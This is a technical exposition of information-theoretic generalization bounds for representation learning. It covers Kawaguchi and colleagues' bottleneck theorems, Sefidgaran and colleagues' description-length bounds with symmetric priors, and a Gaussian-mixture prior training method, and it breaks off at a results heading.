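The theorem gives a usable bound in small cases. In the four-value example, with the encoder that merges the equal pairs and the best decoder, the bound on the excess error rate falls to 0.1 at about 500 examples. This is at 95% confidence, with a suitable choice of the theorem's free constant. A textbook argument gives the same bound at only about 220 examples, by applying Hoeffding's inequality to all four ways a decoder can label two representation values.

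For continuous inputs, I(X;U|Y) can be infinite. In that case, Kawaguchi and colleagues round the representations into bins, apply the theorem to the rounded network, and add to the bound twice the largest change that rounding makes to the loss. Wider bins reduce the information but increase this extra term, so the choice of bins alone can't make the bound small.

### Why condition on the label

Because the representation depends on the label only through the input, the chain rule for mutual information gives

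I(X;U|Y) = I(X;U) − I(U;Y).

I(X;U|Y) is the information the representation carries about the input once the label is known. I(X;U) cannot fall below I(U;Y), so reducing it to zero makes the representation useless for predicting the label. But I(X;U|Y) can be zero while the representation keeps everything about the label, provided that the input determines the label and the representation equals the label.

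With noisy labels, the two aims still conflict. In the four-value example, I(U;Y) is at most 0.64 times I(X;U), so at least 36% of the representation's information about the input is surplus. Conditioning on the label also changes little when the representation holds much more than H(Y) bits about the input, because it subtracts at most H(Y). For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, H(Y) is about 10 bits, so if the 45-bit estimate for the best VIB model on ImageNet is right, at least 35 bits remain.

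Fischer had built a training objective on the same quantity in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020). An early preprint minimized I(X;U|Y) − I(U;Y), according to *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020), and a revision added a weight γ:

minimize I(X;U|Y) − γ I(U;Y).

Substituting the identity above turns this into I(X;U) − (1 + γ) I(U;Y). This is the ordinary bottleneck with λ = 1/(1 + γ), and it has the same ideal solutions. Fischer favors γ = 1 (λ = 0.5), arguing that any other value counts the same bits about the label in two different ways.

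To approximate the objective, VIB compares every encoder output with one reference distribution, while the conditional version learns a separate reference for each label. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) describes this as a tighter approximation to the same objective. For the earlier encoder with narrow clusters at 1 and −1, the VIB penalty was 2.31 nats. If there is no label noise and each label's reference has the same center and width as its cluster, the conditional penalty is zero, which is the true value of I(X;U|Y). *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) still uses the method but computes each label's reference from the current training batch instead of learning it.

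An encoder can still memorize its training set. On that set, I(X;U|Y) is then zero and U contains all the label information, so the encoder scores perfectly on Fischer's objective.

### Adding the encoder's information about the training set

The second theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues allows the encoder to learn from S. With probability at least 1 − δ,

generalization error ≤ G₃ √(((I(X;U|Y) + I(W_e;S)) ln 2 + Ĝ₂) / n) + G₁ / √n,

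where G₁ now also grows with √I(W_e;S). To prove it, they list the encoders that the training algorithm is likely to return, apply the first theorem to each one and divide δ among them. If the list has about 2^I(W_e;S) entries, apart from slack, its logarithm adds I(W_e;S) to the numerator.

I(X;U|Y) describes one trained encoder receiving new inputs, whereas I(W_e;S) is an average over all the training sets that the source might have produced, so it is a property of the algorithm rather than of a single run. Compressing the input to make I(X;U|Y) small protects only against overfitting by the decoder, because it leaves the decoder few distinctions with which to overfit. A small I(W_e;S) limits how much the encoder itself can have memorized.

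The bound now correctly gives no guarantee for the memorizing encoder, which fails on new data. This encoder reveals which of the 500,000 inputs labeled 1 were in the training set, so I(W_e;S) is about 40,000 bits, or four per training example. The square root alone is then about 1.7, which puts the bound above 1, the highest possible error rate.

The theorem holds for any split of the network into encoder and decoder, so one can choose the layer that gives the tightest bound. Ending the encoder at a later layer raises I(W_e;S), because the encoder then includes more trained layers, but it usually lowers I(X;U|Y). If the encoder is the whole network, I(X;U|Y) disappears and the result reduces to earlier bounds based on the information between a model and its training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues present compression as one way to control the generalization error, but not a necessary one.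 They report that the sum of the two terms tracked the error of image classifiers better than either term alone.

### Three objections to the theorem

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Sefidgaran and colleagues objected that the second theorem does not support the rate claimed for it. Their first concern is that I(W_e;S) may grow with n. The theorem includes this term, and the published paper gives the rate with I(X;U|Y) alone only for a fixed encoder. But the bound for a trained encoder shrinks only if I(W_e;S) grows more slowly than n, and the theorem does not establish that it does. Suppose that training is deterministic and that almost every change to the training set changes the weights. The weights then identify the training set, and I(W_e;S) grows in proportion to n until the precision of the weights limits it. For a million 32-bit weights, the limit is 32 million bits. With 60,000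 examples, that is 533 bits per example, or about 370 nats, and the square root of 370 is about 19. The objection is sound unless someone shows that a particular algorithm retains much less information about its training set.

The second objection is that the hidden constants turn both informations into entropies. The formulas in the appendix of Kawaguchi and colleagues confirm it. Ĝ₂ contains H(U|X,Y) and H(W_e|S), and

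I(X;U|Y) + H(U|X,Y) = H(U|Y)

I(W_e;S) + H(W_e|S) = H(W_e).

Noise in the encoder therefore cannot help in the way the bottleneck intends. The four-value example makes this visible, in bits:

| Encoder | I(X;U\|Y) | H(U\|X,Y) | Sum, H(U\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge equal pairs | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Merge, then flip 5.4% | 0.289 | 0.304 | 0.593 |
| Merge, then flip 18.9% | 0.114 | 0.700 | 0.814 |

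The noisier encoders have less information about the input, but the quantity in the bound goes up.

Kawaguchi and colleagues reply in part that H(U|X,Y) is zero for most networks, which are deterministic when they make predictions, and does not grow with n for noisy ones. This is correct, but a theorem meant to justify the bottleneck should cover VIB, which depends on noise. They also point out that the same training run can be described as random or, given its random seed, as deterministic. The random description may lower I(W_e;S) but raises H(W_e|S), which they call a trade-off. However, the two terms add up to H(W_e), and knowing the seed can only reduce that entropy on average, so the random description gives no advantage on average in this part of the bound. They also prove that another constant in Ĝ₂ can stay bounded however many encoders are possible, but in one of the cases they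 analyze, H(W_e) itself grows with the logarithm of that number.

Ĝ₂ has one more sizable component, a sensitivity term that grows with the square root of the number of nuisance variables, such as lighting or position in a photograph. With 1,000 nuisance variables, each able to change the log-probability of a representation by one bit, this term adds about 50 bits at n = 60,000.

The last objection is to G₃, which may grow exponentially. For each class, it adds up the loss at every typical representation value, multiplied by the square root of that value's probability:

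G₃ = max over y of Σ_u loss(u, y) √(2|Y| p(u|y)).

If 2^k values are equally likely, the square roots of their probabilities add up to 2^(k/2), so the exponential that the proof removed from under the bound's square root now multiplies that root. With ten classes, 20 bits per class and a loss of 0.1 at every value, G₃ is about 458, and the main term is about 7 at n = 60,000 even without Ĝ₂.

The appendix partly addresses this too. G₃ stays below a constant if the products of squared loss and probability, sorted from largest to smallest, decrease at least exponentially. But that constant depends on how quickly they decrease, and it is very large when they are spread evenly over many values. G₃ also vanishes if the decoder is right at every typical value, but the population risk is then already close to zero, so the theorem adds little.

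The second theorem thus shows that a bound for trained encoders has to include what the encoder learned from the training set, and the memorizing encoder proves that I(X;U|Y) alone is not enough. The theorem has not been shown to work as a numerical guarantee for a real network.

### From encoder information to code length

H(W_e) is roughly the average number of bits needed to write down the trained encoder, so it has a concrete meaning even if it may be discouraging as a bound. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to connect the information bottleneck with minimum description length, a principle for choosing models that give a short total description of the model and the data.

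They consider all m training inputs together, X^m, and their representations under the trained encoder, U^m. The chain rule expands the information that X^m shares with the pair (U^m, W_e) in two ways:

I(X^m; U^m, W_e) = I(X^m; W_e) + I(X^m; U^m | W_e)

I(X^m; U^m, W_e) = I(X^m; U^m) + I(X^m; W_e | U^m).

Setting the right-hand sides equal gives

I(X^m; U^m) = I(X^m; U^m | W_e) + I(X^m; W_e) − I(X^m; W_e | U^m).

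The first term on the right is the ordinary bottleneck quantity, with the encoder known. The second is how much the encoder depends on the training inputs. Mutual information is never negative, so dropping the last term leaves an upper bound:

I(X^m; U^m) ≤ I(X^m; U^m | W_e) + I(X^m; W_e).

The dropped term matters for the memorizing encoder. With m = 10,000, the first term is about 10,000 bits, one per label, and the second is about 40,000. The last term is also about 40,000, because the labels alone give almost no information about which inputs the encoder stored. It cancels the second, leaving I(X^m; U^m) at just 10,000 bits. Measuring the representations of the training set together therefore also fails to detect memorization, so what the encoder learned from the training set must be counted separately.

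Yang and colleagues bound that entry by a code length. Let θ be the encoder's parameters, stored with finite precision, and let L(θ) be their length in bits under a prefix-free code, one in which no codeword begins another. Then

I(X^m; W_e) ≤ I(W_e;S) ≤ H(W_e) ≤ H(θ) ≤ E[L(θ)].

The first step holds because S contains X^m, and the second because mutual information never exceeds entropy. The third step holds because the parameters determine the encoder, and the last is Shannon's source coding theorem. Because the chain includes H(W_e), a short code bounds both H(W_e|S) and I(W_e;S), so answering the encoder's part of the second objection requires nothing more.

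A short code is needed, since writing out a million 32-bit weights still takes 32 million bits. Yang and colleagues avoid designing one by training a network on growing portions of the data and using each version to encode the next block of labels. From the total, they subtract the number of bits that the final network needs to encode all the training labels. The average difference, called the prequential regret, is at least I(θ; Y^m | X^m) under a condition that they expect most networks that nearly fit their training data to meet. In their experiments, the regret closely followed the generalization error.

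However, this surplus does not bound I(W_e;S). The coding scheme assumes that sender and receiver both have the training inputs, so I(θ; Y^m | X^m) measures only the information the parameters hold about the labels beyond what the inputs reveal. When the inputs determine the labels, as in the memorizing example, that quantity is zero, while I(W_e;S) is about 40,000 bits.

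## The view that generalization follows from the description length of the representations

Measuring the representations of the training set does not reveal the memorizing encoder. The separate term I(W_e;S) does, but it is hard to bound for a real network. Sefidgaran and colleagues instead proposed measuring the length of a single description that covers the representations of both the training examples and n examples the learner never saw. If an encoder treats the unseen examples differently, the description must include that difference, which makes it longer.

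From this idea, Sefidgaran and colleagues derived a bound on the generalization error that involves the encoder but not the decoder. It is the fullest statement of the separate roles of the two. They presented the bound in their paper on minimum description length at NeurIPS 2023 and followed it with a paper on Gaussian mixture priors at ICLR 2025.

### A game of sending labels

The approach builds on a communication game. Blum and Langford (2003), in *PAC-MDL Bounds*, showed that several standard generalization bounds depend on how many bits it takes to send labels to someone who already has the inputs. The game goes like this:

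1. Alice receives n labeled training examples and n unlabeled test examples.
2. Bob receives all 2n inputs without labels, in an agreed order that hides which ones belong to the training set.
3. Alice sends a string σ in a code that the two settled on beforehand, and Bob works out a label for every input from it.

Alice does not know the test labels, so she can only send guesses. Suppose that her string gives Bob the right label for every training example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong labels on the test examples is then at most

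(|σ| + log₂(1/δ)) / n,

where |σ| is the length of the string in bits.

The proof starts with a single string σ, which gives Bob 2n labels, of which k are wrong. Every way of dividing the 2n inputs into training and test halves is equally likely. The training labels are all correct only if all k errors fall in the test half, which has probability at most 2^(−k). If k is larger than |σ| + log₂(1/δ), this probability is below δ · 2^(−|σ|). In a prefix-free code, the numbers 2^(−|σ|) add up to at most 1, so the probability that at least one string has more than |σ| + log₂(1/δ) errors but none in the training half is at most δ.

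Suppose n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, and the inputs are numbers. If Alice's rule is to answer 1 above some threshold, she only needs to tell Bob where the threshold falls in the sorted list of 20,000 inputs. That takes 15 bits, and the bound on the test error is 0.2%. If she uses the memorizing encoder instead, she must tell him which 5,000 or so of the 20,000 inputs get a 1. That takes about 16,000 bits, more than one per training example, so the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

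The game also covers the classical theory based on VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Rules with VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most (2en/d)^d ways, so a string of about d log₂(2en/d) bits is always enough to specify the labels.

In Sefidgaran and colleagues' version of the game, both players know the true labels of all 2n examples, and Alice sends the network's predictions. She plays many independent rounds and encodes them as one block, so the description length is a relative entropy rather than the length of a single string. This relative entropy compares the distribution of the 2n predictions with a reference distribution that both players share. The resulting bound on the expected generalization error is √(2 × description length of the predictions / n).

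This bound is awkward as a training objective because constant predictions have the shortest description but usually a large empirical risk. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore went back to measuring the description length of the representations, which leaves the decoder free to fit the labels. Short descriptions and low risk still conflict, because a constant representation has zero description length and no decoder can predict the labels from it. But the encoder and the decoder now each have their own term to minimize.

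### The ghost set and same-label swaps

The proof represents new data with a ghost set S′ of n further examples, drawn from the same source as the training set S but not used in training. These examples exist only in the argument. The average loss on S′ equals the population risk in expectation, so the expected generalization error is the expected difference between the average losses on S′ and on S.

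In the original game, hiding which examples came from the training set made all divisions equally likely. This does not work for representations when one training set S shapes both the encoder and the decoder. Exchanging a training example for a ghost example changes S, and training on the new S would produce a different encoder and decoder. A description of the shuffled outputs would then have to cover the decoder as well.

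Sefidgaran and colleagues instead leave both sets and the trained network unchanged. They swap only the representations, along with the decoder's predictions from them, and only between examples with the same label. The labels must match because otherwise a swap can change the total number of errors. If a training image of a 3 and a ghost image of a 7 are both classified correctly, swapping their representations turns two correct predictions into two errors. If both images show a 3, a swap can move an error from one set to the other but cannot change the total.

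The reference distribution has to respect these swaps. A symmetric prior Q is a distribution over all 2n representations that may depend on the inputs and labels of both sets and on the encoder. With the inputs held in place, it must give the same probability to the representations after any rearrangement among examples with the same label. The description length of the representations is

MDL(Q) = E[D(P(U,U′ | X,X′,W_e) ‖ Q)],

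where U and X are the n training representations and inputs, U′ and X′ are those of the ghost set, and P is the distribution of the encoder's outputs. The expectation is over both sets and the training algorithm. For a deterministic encoder with finitely many outputs, the relative entropy is −log Q(U,U′), the length of the codeword that an ideal code for Q would assign to the actual representations.

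Without the symmetry condition, every encoder could have a description length of zero, because Q may depend on the encoder and the inputs and so could be set equal to P. The condition rules this out whenever same-label inputs have different representations. For a deterministic encoder, the best symmetric prior spreads its probability evenly over all distinct ways of rearranging the actual representations among inputs with the same label. MDL(Q) is then the average logarithm of the number of these arrangements.

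For the memorizing encoder, with its million inputs and 10,000 training examples, the two sets together contain about 10,000 examples labeled 1. The half from the training set have the representation 1, and nearly all the others have 0. There are about 2^10,000 ways to arrange these representations among the examples, so the description length is about 10,000 bits, or 6,900 nats. The examples labeled 0 all have the representation 0 and add nothing to the description length. An encoder that outputs the correct label for every input has only one possible arrangement, so its description length is zero.

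### The encoder-only bound

The main theorem of the 2023 paper states that, for K classes and the loss that counts wrong predictions,

E[generalization error] ≤ 2√((2 MDL(Q) + K + 2) / n) + ε.

The left side averages over training sets and any randomness in training. MDL(Q) is in nats. The term K + 2 accounts for the difference in label counts between the training and ghost sets, which rarely contain each label the same number of times. The allowance ε is zero if the description reproduces the representations exactly, and positive if it describes a simplified encoder. The theorem holds for any symmetric prior, so the bound is valid even if the prior is not the best one.

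With n = 10,000 and two classes, the bound is 0.04 for the encoder that outputs the correct label and 2.35 for the memorizing encoder. The second value is too large to guarantee anything, as it should be for an encoder that memorizes.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of Q. VIB's standard Gaussian, used independently for every example, is a symmetric prior. With this prior, the encoder with two narrow clusters has a description length of 2.31 nats per example, which makes the bound 6.1 at any sample size. With a matching reference for each label and no label noise, the bound returns to 0.04 at n = 10,000.

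The 2025 paper restates the 2023 bound as √((2 MDL(Q) + K + 2)/n), omitting the factor of 2 in front of the square root. The version in the NeurIPS proceedings includes this factor in both the introduction and the theorem, and it follows from the proof. The restated bound is therefore half the size of the original, so a comparison based on it understates the improvement that the 2025 theorem brings.

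### The proof, and where the decoder drops out

For an exact description, with ε = 0, the proof has five steps. It uses a positive number t, chosen at the end.

1. Write the expected generalization error as the expected value of (ghost errors − training errors)/n, and let f be t times this difference.
2. Change the measure. For any function f and distributions P and Q, a lemma of Donsker and Varadhan states that E_P[f] ≤ D(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^f]. Here P is the real process. Under Q, the data, the encoder and the decoder stay the same, but the representations come from the symmetric prior.
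3. Pair each training example with a ghost example of the same label for as long as partners remain, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the representations. By symmetry this changes nothing under Q. A pair with one error adds t/n or −t/n to f with equal probability, and any other pair adds nothing. On average, each pair multiplies e^f by at most (e^(t/n) + e^(−t/n))/2, which is at most e^(t²/2n²).
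4. Account for the examples without a partner. If the training set has 5,100 examples labeled 1 and the ghost set has 4,950, then 150 in each set lack one. Each such training example, matched with a leftover ghost example, adds at most t/n to f. Together with the swaps, this bounds log E_Q[e^f] by 2t²/n + (K + 2)/2.
5. Divide by t, which gives a bound of (2 MDL(Q) + K + 2)/(2t) + 2t/n. The best t makes the two terms equal, and each is then √((2 MDL(Q) + K + 2)/n). Their sum has the factor 2.

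The decoder drops out in steps 2 and 3. In step 2, P and Q use the same decoder, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio inside the relative entropy, leaving only the distributions of the representations. Step 3 moves errors between the sets regardless of how the decoder made them. The decoder may depend on the training set in any way, because the swaps change neither the set nor the decoder.

Because the bound has to hold for even the worst decoder, it can be loose for others. Sefidgaran and colleagues note that this can happen when a decoder ignores U, for example. If such a decoder always gives the same answer, its expected generalization error is zero, however long the description of the representations. A short description is therefore sufficient for a small generalization error, by the theorem, but not necessary.

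They also prove a version that holds with high probability. For any t fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ghost set's average loss exceeds the empirical risk by at most

(D + (K + 2)/2 + log(1/δ)) / t + 2t/n,

where D is the relative entropy for the actual encoder and the two actual sets of inputs. Replacing the ghost loss with the population risk changes log(1/δ) to log(2/δ) and adds √(log(2/δ)/n).

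### A threshold classifier

A joint description can be far shorter than the sum of separate ones. Sefidgaran and colleagues illustrate this with classifiers that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is at least a threshold τ. The true labels follow a rule of the same kind. On 2n inputs, these classifiers can produce at most 2n + 1 different sequences of predicted labels, one for each position of the threshold among the sorted inputs. With a uniform prior over these sequences, describing any of them takes log(2n + 1) nats. The bound for predicted labels is then √(2 log(2n + 1)/n), which is 0.045 at n = 10,000 and 0.005 at a million.

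If the prior must treat the examples independently, then even with the best such prior, the training examples alone contribute n times Î(X;Ŷ) to the description length, where Î(X;Ŷ) is the mutual information between inputs and predictions in the sample. A good classifier's predictions match the labels, so this information approaches H(Y), or 0.69 nats for two equally common labels. The bound therefore cannot fall below √(2 × 0.69) = 1.18, however large the sample. It stays this high because an independent description needs about one bit for every prediction, even though a joint description needs only the position of one threshold.

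Sefidgaran and colleagues take this as a reason to replace the bottleneck's mutual information penalty with a relative entropy that reflects the encoder's structure. The example supports their main point, because a classifier with a single adjustable number can hardly overfit 10,000 examples, yet its mutual information is as high as that of any other accurate classifier.

However, the example concerns predictions, and its prior depends on the inputs in a way that the encoder theorem does not allow. That prior gives positive probability only to answers that switch once along the sorted list, whereas a prior for the encoder theorem must also allow every same-label rearrangement of those answers. With clean labels, this requirement adds little to the description length. If the encoder outputs the thresholded value, only the few ghost inputs between the learned and the true threshold have an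 unusual representation, and locating each one takes about log n nats. With noisy labels, the increase is large. In the four-value example, even the correct merge has a description length of about 0.65n nats, which keeps the bound at 2.3 for every n.

### Describing the representations approximately

Many networks give every input its own representation. If the representations are continuous and the encoder is deterministic, the relative entropy to any continuous prior is infinite, because the encoder puts all its probability on a point that has zero probability under the prior. A prior made of the observed points does not help much, because with 10,000 examples of each of two labels and no repeated values, there are 10,000! arrangements per label, or about 16 nats per training example.

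Sefidgaran and colleagues avoid this by describing a simplified encoder Ŵ_e. Their own illustration has an input X between 0 and 1 and the representation

U = −1 + X/5 if X is below 0.5, and U = 1 + X/5 if it is above.

All values of U fall between −1 and −0.9 or between 1.1 and 1.2. Because each X has its own U, I(X;U) is infinite. Replacing every representation with the center of its cluster, −0.95 or 1.15, moves none of them by more than 0.05. If X is uniform, the replacement carries exactly one bit about the input.

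Geometric compression is the gathering of representations around a few centers. Mutual information does not measure it, because inputs remain distinguishable however close their representations are, but the length of an approximate description does. For example, if the label is 0 in the left cluster and 1 in the right, the label determines the approximate representation, so the description length given the label falls from infinity to zero.

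The theorem's ε, however, limits how much the expected generalization error of the real network may exceed that of the network with the simplified encoder and the same decoder, and is not a distance. In the example, a decoder that checks the sign of U gives the same answers for both encoders, so ε is zero. If a decoder had a boundary inside one of the clusters, its answers for the two encoders could differ on many inputs, so ε could be large even though no representation moved far.

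The bound can therefore still depend on the decoder through ε, even though its first term does not. The condition also compares two generalization errors that nobody can calculate. A practical substitute is to check how often the two networks disagree. If their predictions differ with probability at most ε/2 on both the training examples and new inputs, their generalization errors differ by at most ε.

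Unlike the noise in VIB, the simplification is used only in the calculation, and the decoder still receives U itself. One can simplify by adding a little noise to the encoder's weights or outputs, or by rounding them. More noise tends to shorten the description and increase ε, and Sefidgaran and colleagues suggest tuning its amount.

The approximate version also matters for their claim that description length captures the simplicity of an encoder. They object to mutual information partly because it stays the same under any one-to-one relabeling of the representations, even one that scatters neat clusters. The exact MDL(Q) also stays the same if the prior is relabeled too, because relative entropy does not change. Distances between representations affect the description length only when the description is approximate or the prior has a restricted form, such as a Gaussian.

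### A faster rate when the training error is zero

In the original game, error-free training labels gave a bound of about |σ|/n. The 2023 theorem has a square root, which makes its bound much larger when |σ|/n is small. For example, a description of 500 nats for 50,000 training examples is only 0.01 nats per example, but the 2023 bound with ten classes is 0.28.

The sequel by Sefidgaran and colleagues recovers most of the faster rate with a different measure of the gap between two error rates a and b:

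h_D(a, b) = 2h((a + b)/2) − h(a) − h(b),

where h is the entropy of a coin in bits. The function comes from the combinatorics of the game. Suppose that 2n predictions contain k errors and a random shuffle divides them into two halves. The probability that j errors land in the ghost half is C(n, j) C(n, k − j) / C(2n, k), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. For large n this is roughly 2^(−n·h_D(j/n, (k−j)/n)). A large h_D therefore means that chance alone would rarely produce so uneven a split.

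h_D(a, b) is never less than (a − b)², so an upper bound on h_D limits the square of the generalization gap. When there are no training errors, the bound limits the gap itself, because h_D(a, 0) is never less than a.

The 2025 theorem states that, for n of at least 10 and any symmetric prior,

E[h_D(ghost error, training error)] ≤ (MDL(Q) + log₂ n) / n + E[R].

MDL(Q) must be in bits here to match h_D. The residual R again accounts for unequal label counts. Let d be the share of training examples with no same-label partner in the ghost set. R is the largest possible increase in h(a) + h(b) when the two error rates each move at most d towards the other, without crossing. The proof uses the same change of measure as before, but averages over all rearrangements within each class instead of over swaps in fixed pairs.

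If R is negligible and the training error is zero, the generalization error is at most about MDL(Q)/n. The 500 nats in the example are 721 bits, so with n = 50,000 the bound drops from 0.28 to 0.015.

Sefidgaran and colleagues treat R as negligible for large n. They support this with a calculation for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at a training error of 5%, where R is at most about a tenth of the generalization error. But R matters more at zero training error, where the entropy function is steepest. In the example, d is typically about 0.0076 if the ten classes are equally common. Including R at this value of d raises the bound from 0.015 to about 0.044, which is still less than a sixth of the 2023 bound.

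The theorem also cannot certify a generalization error below about 2d, which is 0.015 here. If the gap between the two error rates is no larger than 2d, R equals h_D by definition, and the inequality holds whatever the description length. The rate of MDL(Q)/n therefore describes the theorem fairly only for larger gaps, and d shrinks only as √(K/n).

Sefidgaran and colleagues (2025) write that because the bound does not depend on the decoder, it justifies the intuition that the "main goal of the encoder part is to seek a good generalization capability", while the decoder's is "to seek to minimize the empirical risk". Their premise is slightly too strong, since R depends on both error rates and therefore on the decoder. It is accurate for MDL(Q), which is usually the largest term and the only one that a designer can reduce by changing the encoder.

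A high-probability version replaces the expected relative entropy with its actual value and log n with log(n/δ). *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-View Representation Learning and Application to Regularization*, a follow-up from April 2025, covers the case where several encoders each receive a different view of the input and send their representations to one decoder.

To use MDL(Q) as a penalty, a trainer needs a prior and must build it from only the training half of the data. A prior fitted to that half may favor the training representations over the ghost ones and so break the symmetry. An appendix to the 2025 paper shows that the bounds still hold, but are slightly looser, if the prior is nearly symmetric.

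## Training an encoder with a learned prior

The quality of the description-length bound depends on the prior, and VIB's single standard Gaussian is a poor one. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore adapt the prior to the representations during training and penalize the resulting description length.

### Several Gaussians for each class

Sefidgaran and colleagues' first version, category-dependent VIB (2023), keeps VIB's Gaussian encoder and changes only the prior. Each class has M Gaussians, and the penalty compares an image only with those of its class. After every training step, a moving average shifts the means and variances of these Gaussians slightly towards the current representations. The slow updates stop the prior from fitting the latest batch too closely, which partly makes up for the missing ghost set.

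The penalty in the variational information bottleneck (VIB) pulls every representation towards the origin, which brings the classes closer together, while the prediction loss pushes them apart. Class-dependent Gaussian priors remove most of this conflict. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional encoder and a linear decoder, priors with five Gaussians per class improved both the generalization error and the population risk by about 2.5% over VIB, averaged over five runs.

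This penalty is closer to the information bottleneck than its origin suggests, because it is an upper estimate of I(X;U|Y), the quantity behind Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck. Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge the connection. Given the labels, the prior treats the examples independently. The best such prior for a class is the average of the encoder's output distributions over that class. With this prior, the mean penalty on the training set equals the empirical I(X;U|Y), and any other independent prior gives a larger value.

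The penalty encourages geometric compression because the prior has a limited number of Gaussians. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the ideal prior for one class is a mixture of 5,000 Gaussians. A prior with only five can approximate it only if the representations cluster around a few centres.

Independence weakens the 2023 bound, though. If unseen images take as many nats to describe as training images, a penalty of p nats per image gives a description length of 2pn. The bound is then at least 4√p, so it exceeds 1 unless p is below 1/16 of a nat. The theorem motivates the penalty, but it will rarely give a useful guarantee for a trained network.

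### The mixture algorithm

In 2025 Sefidgaran and colleagues combined the Gaussians of each class c into a mixture,

Q_c = Σₘ α_{c,m} N(μ_{c,m}, σ²_{c,m}),

where the weights α_{c,m} add up to 1. The relative entropy between a Gaussian and a mixture has no closed form, so they bound it. Let Pᵢ be the encoder's output distribution for image i, and let Dᵢₘ be its relative entropy to the m-th Gaussian of the image's class. For any nonnegative γᵢₘ that add up to 1 over m,

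D(Pᵢ‖Q_c) ≤ Σₘ γᵢₘ (Dᵢₘ + log(γᵢₘ / α_{c,m})).

The values of γ that minimize the right-hand side are called responsibilities. They measure how much each centre accounts for the image. Training then goes as follows:

1. Give every centre the weight 1/M and a random width. Run a large batch through the untrained encoder and, for each class, take the mean of one random image as the first centre. Pick each further centre from a new batch, choosing an image with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing centre. This procedure, k-means++, spreads the centres out.
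2. For each image in a training batch, compute the responsibilities γᵢₘ = αₘ exp(−Dᵢₘ) / Σₖ αₖ exp(−Dᵢₖ), using the centres of its own class.
3. Add λ times the penalty −Σᵢ log Σₘ αₘ exp(−Dᵢₘ) to the prediction loss, and adjust the encoder and decoder. This penalty is the bound above with the best γ inserted.
4. Calculate a target for each centre. The target mean μ* is the average of the encoder's means, weighted by γ. The target variance σ*² is the weighted average of the encoder's variance plus the squared distance from the current centre. The target weight α* is the centre's share of the total responsibility in its class.
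5. Move each centre a little: μ becomes (1 − η₁)μ + η₁μ* plus Gaussian noise. The variance follows the same rule with η₂, and the weight follows it with η₃ and no noise. Return to step 2.

Steps 2 and 4 resemble expectation–maximization, the standard way to fit a mixture to a fixed set of points, except that here each point is a distribution that changes as the encoder trains.

The noise and the small steps limit how much any one training image can influence the prior, which partly preserves the symmetry that the theorem requires. An appendix gives a bound for priors chosen with differential privacy, a condition under which changing one training example multiplies the probability of any resulting prior by at most e^ε. For such priors, the bound on h_D grows by about ε²/2, or 0.125 for ε = 0.5. Sefidgaran and colleagues do not calculate ε for their updates and leave the exact effect of the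 broken symmetry to future work.

The penalty can be interpreted as a code length. For a representation that matches a centre of weight α, the penalty is at most log(1/α) nats, the length of the code that identifies that centre. The penalty is 3.0 nats per image for a class spread evenly over 20 distant centres and zero for a class gathered at one centre of weight 1.

### One update with two centres and three points

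Suppose the representation has one coordinate and a class has centres at −1 and 1, each with weight 0.5. A batch contains three images of this class, with encoder means −1, 0.5 and 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every variance be 1, so that Dᵢₘ is half the squared distance between an image's encoder mean and a centre.

| Encoder mean | γ for centre −1 | γ for centre 1 | Penalty (nats) | Point towards which the penalty pulls |
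|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.57 | −0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 1.17 | 0.96 |

The last column is the average of the two centres, weighted by γ. This average comes from differentiating the penalty with respect to the encoder's mean. VIB's standard Gaussian would pull all three points towards 0, whereas the mixture barely moves the middle point and pulls the others towards separate places.

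The right-hand centre has a total responsibility of 0.119 + 0.731 + 0.982 = 1.832. Its target mean is

(0.119 × (−1) + 0.731 × 0.5 + 0.982 × 2) / 1.832 = 1.21,

its target weight is 1.832/3 = 0.61, and its target variance is 1.90. The left-hand centre has a target mean of −0.61, a weight of 0.39 and a variance of 1.66.

The centres hardly move in a single step. Sefidgaran and colleagues set η₁ and η₃ to 0.01 and η₂ to 0.0005 in their experiments. With these values, before noise is added, the centres move from −1 and 1 to −0.996 and 1.002, and the weights become 0.499 and 0.501. The variances increase by less than 0.001.

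### The lossy variant and attention

The exact version did better than VIB and category-dependent VIB, but a lossy version did better still, and the published results use it. The lossy version measures the description length of noisy representations, while the decoder receives the original representations.

The noise has two parts. The first part blurs each encoder mean and each centre with variance √d/2, where d is the number of coordinates in the representation. The experiments use 64 coordinates, so this variance is 4. The second part adds a small constant to the variances of the encoder and the prior, which keeps the penalty finite even for a nearly deterministic encoder.

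The distance between an encoder mean μₓ and a centre μₘ now contributes ‖μₓ − μₘ‖²/√d to the relative entropy. Expanding the square gives

γₘ ∝ βₘ exp(2⟨μₓ, μₘ⟩ / √d),

where βₘ collects the centre's weight, its length and the terms for the widths. The published formula lacks the factor 2 that the stated noise variance implies, but this does not affect the comparison that follows.

The expression resembles attention, the core operation of transformer networks. An attention layer takes the inner product of a query vector with each key vector, divides by √d, exponentiates the results and normalizes them to obtain weights. Here the encoder mean acts as the query and the centres as the keys. Unlike a transformer, the method has no learned matrices for queries and keys, and it multiplies each score by βₘ.

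The pull on the encoder also resembles attention. It points towards the γ-weighted average of the centres, just as an attention layer outputs a weighted average of its stored vectors. Sefidgaran and colleagues suggest applying the method to self-attention layers, but they tested it only on convolutional encoders, so it is unknown whether the resemblance is useful in practice.

The experiments also average the upper bound on the relative entropy with a lower estimate, because the average was more accurate in earlier work on mixtures. The averaging slightly changes the weights in the updates.

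### Results on image classification

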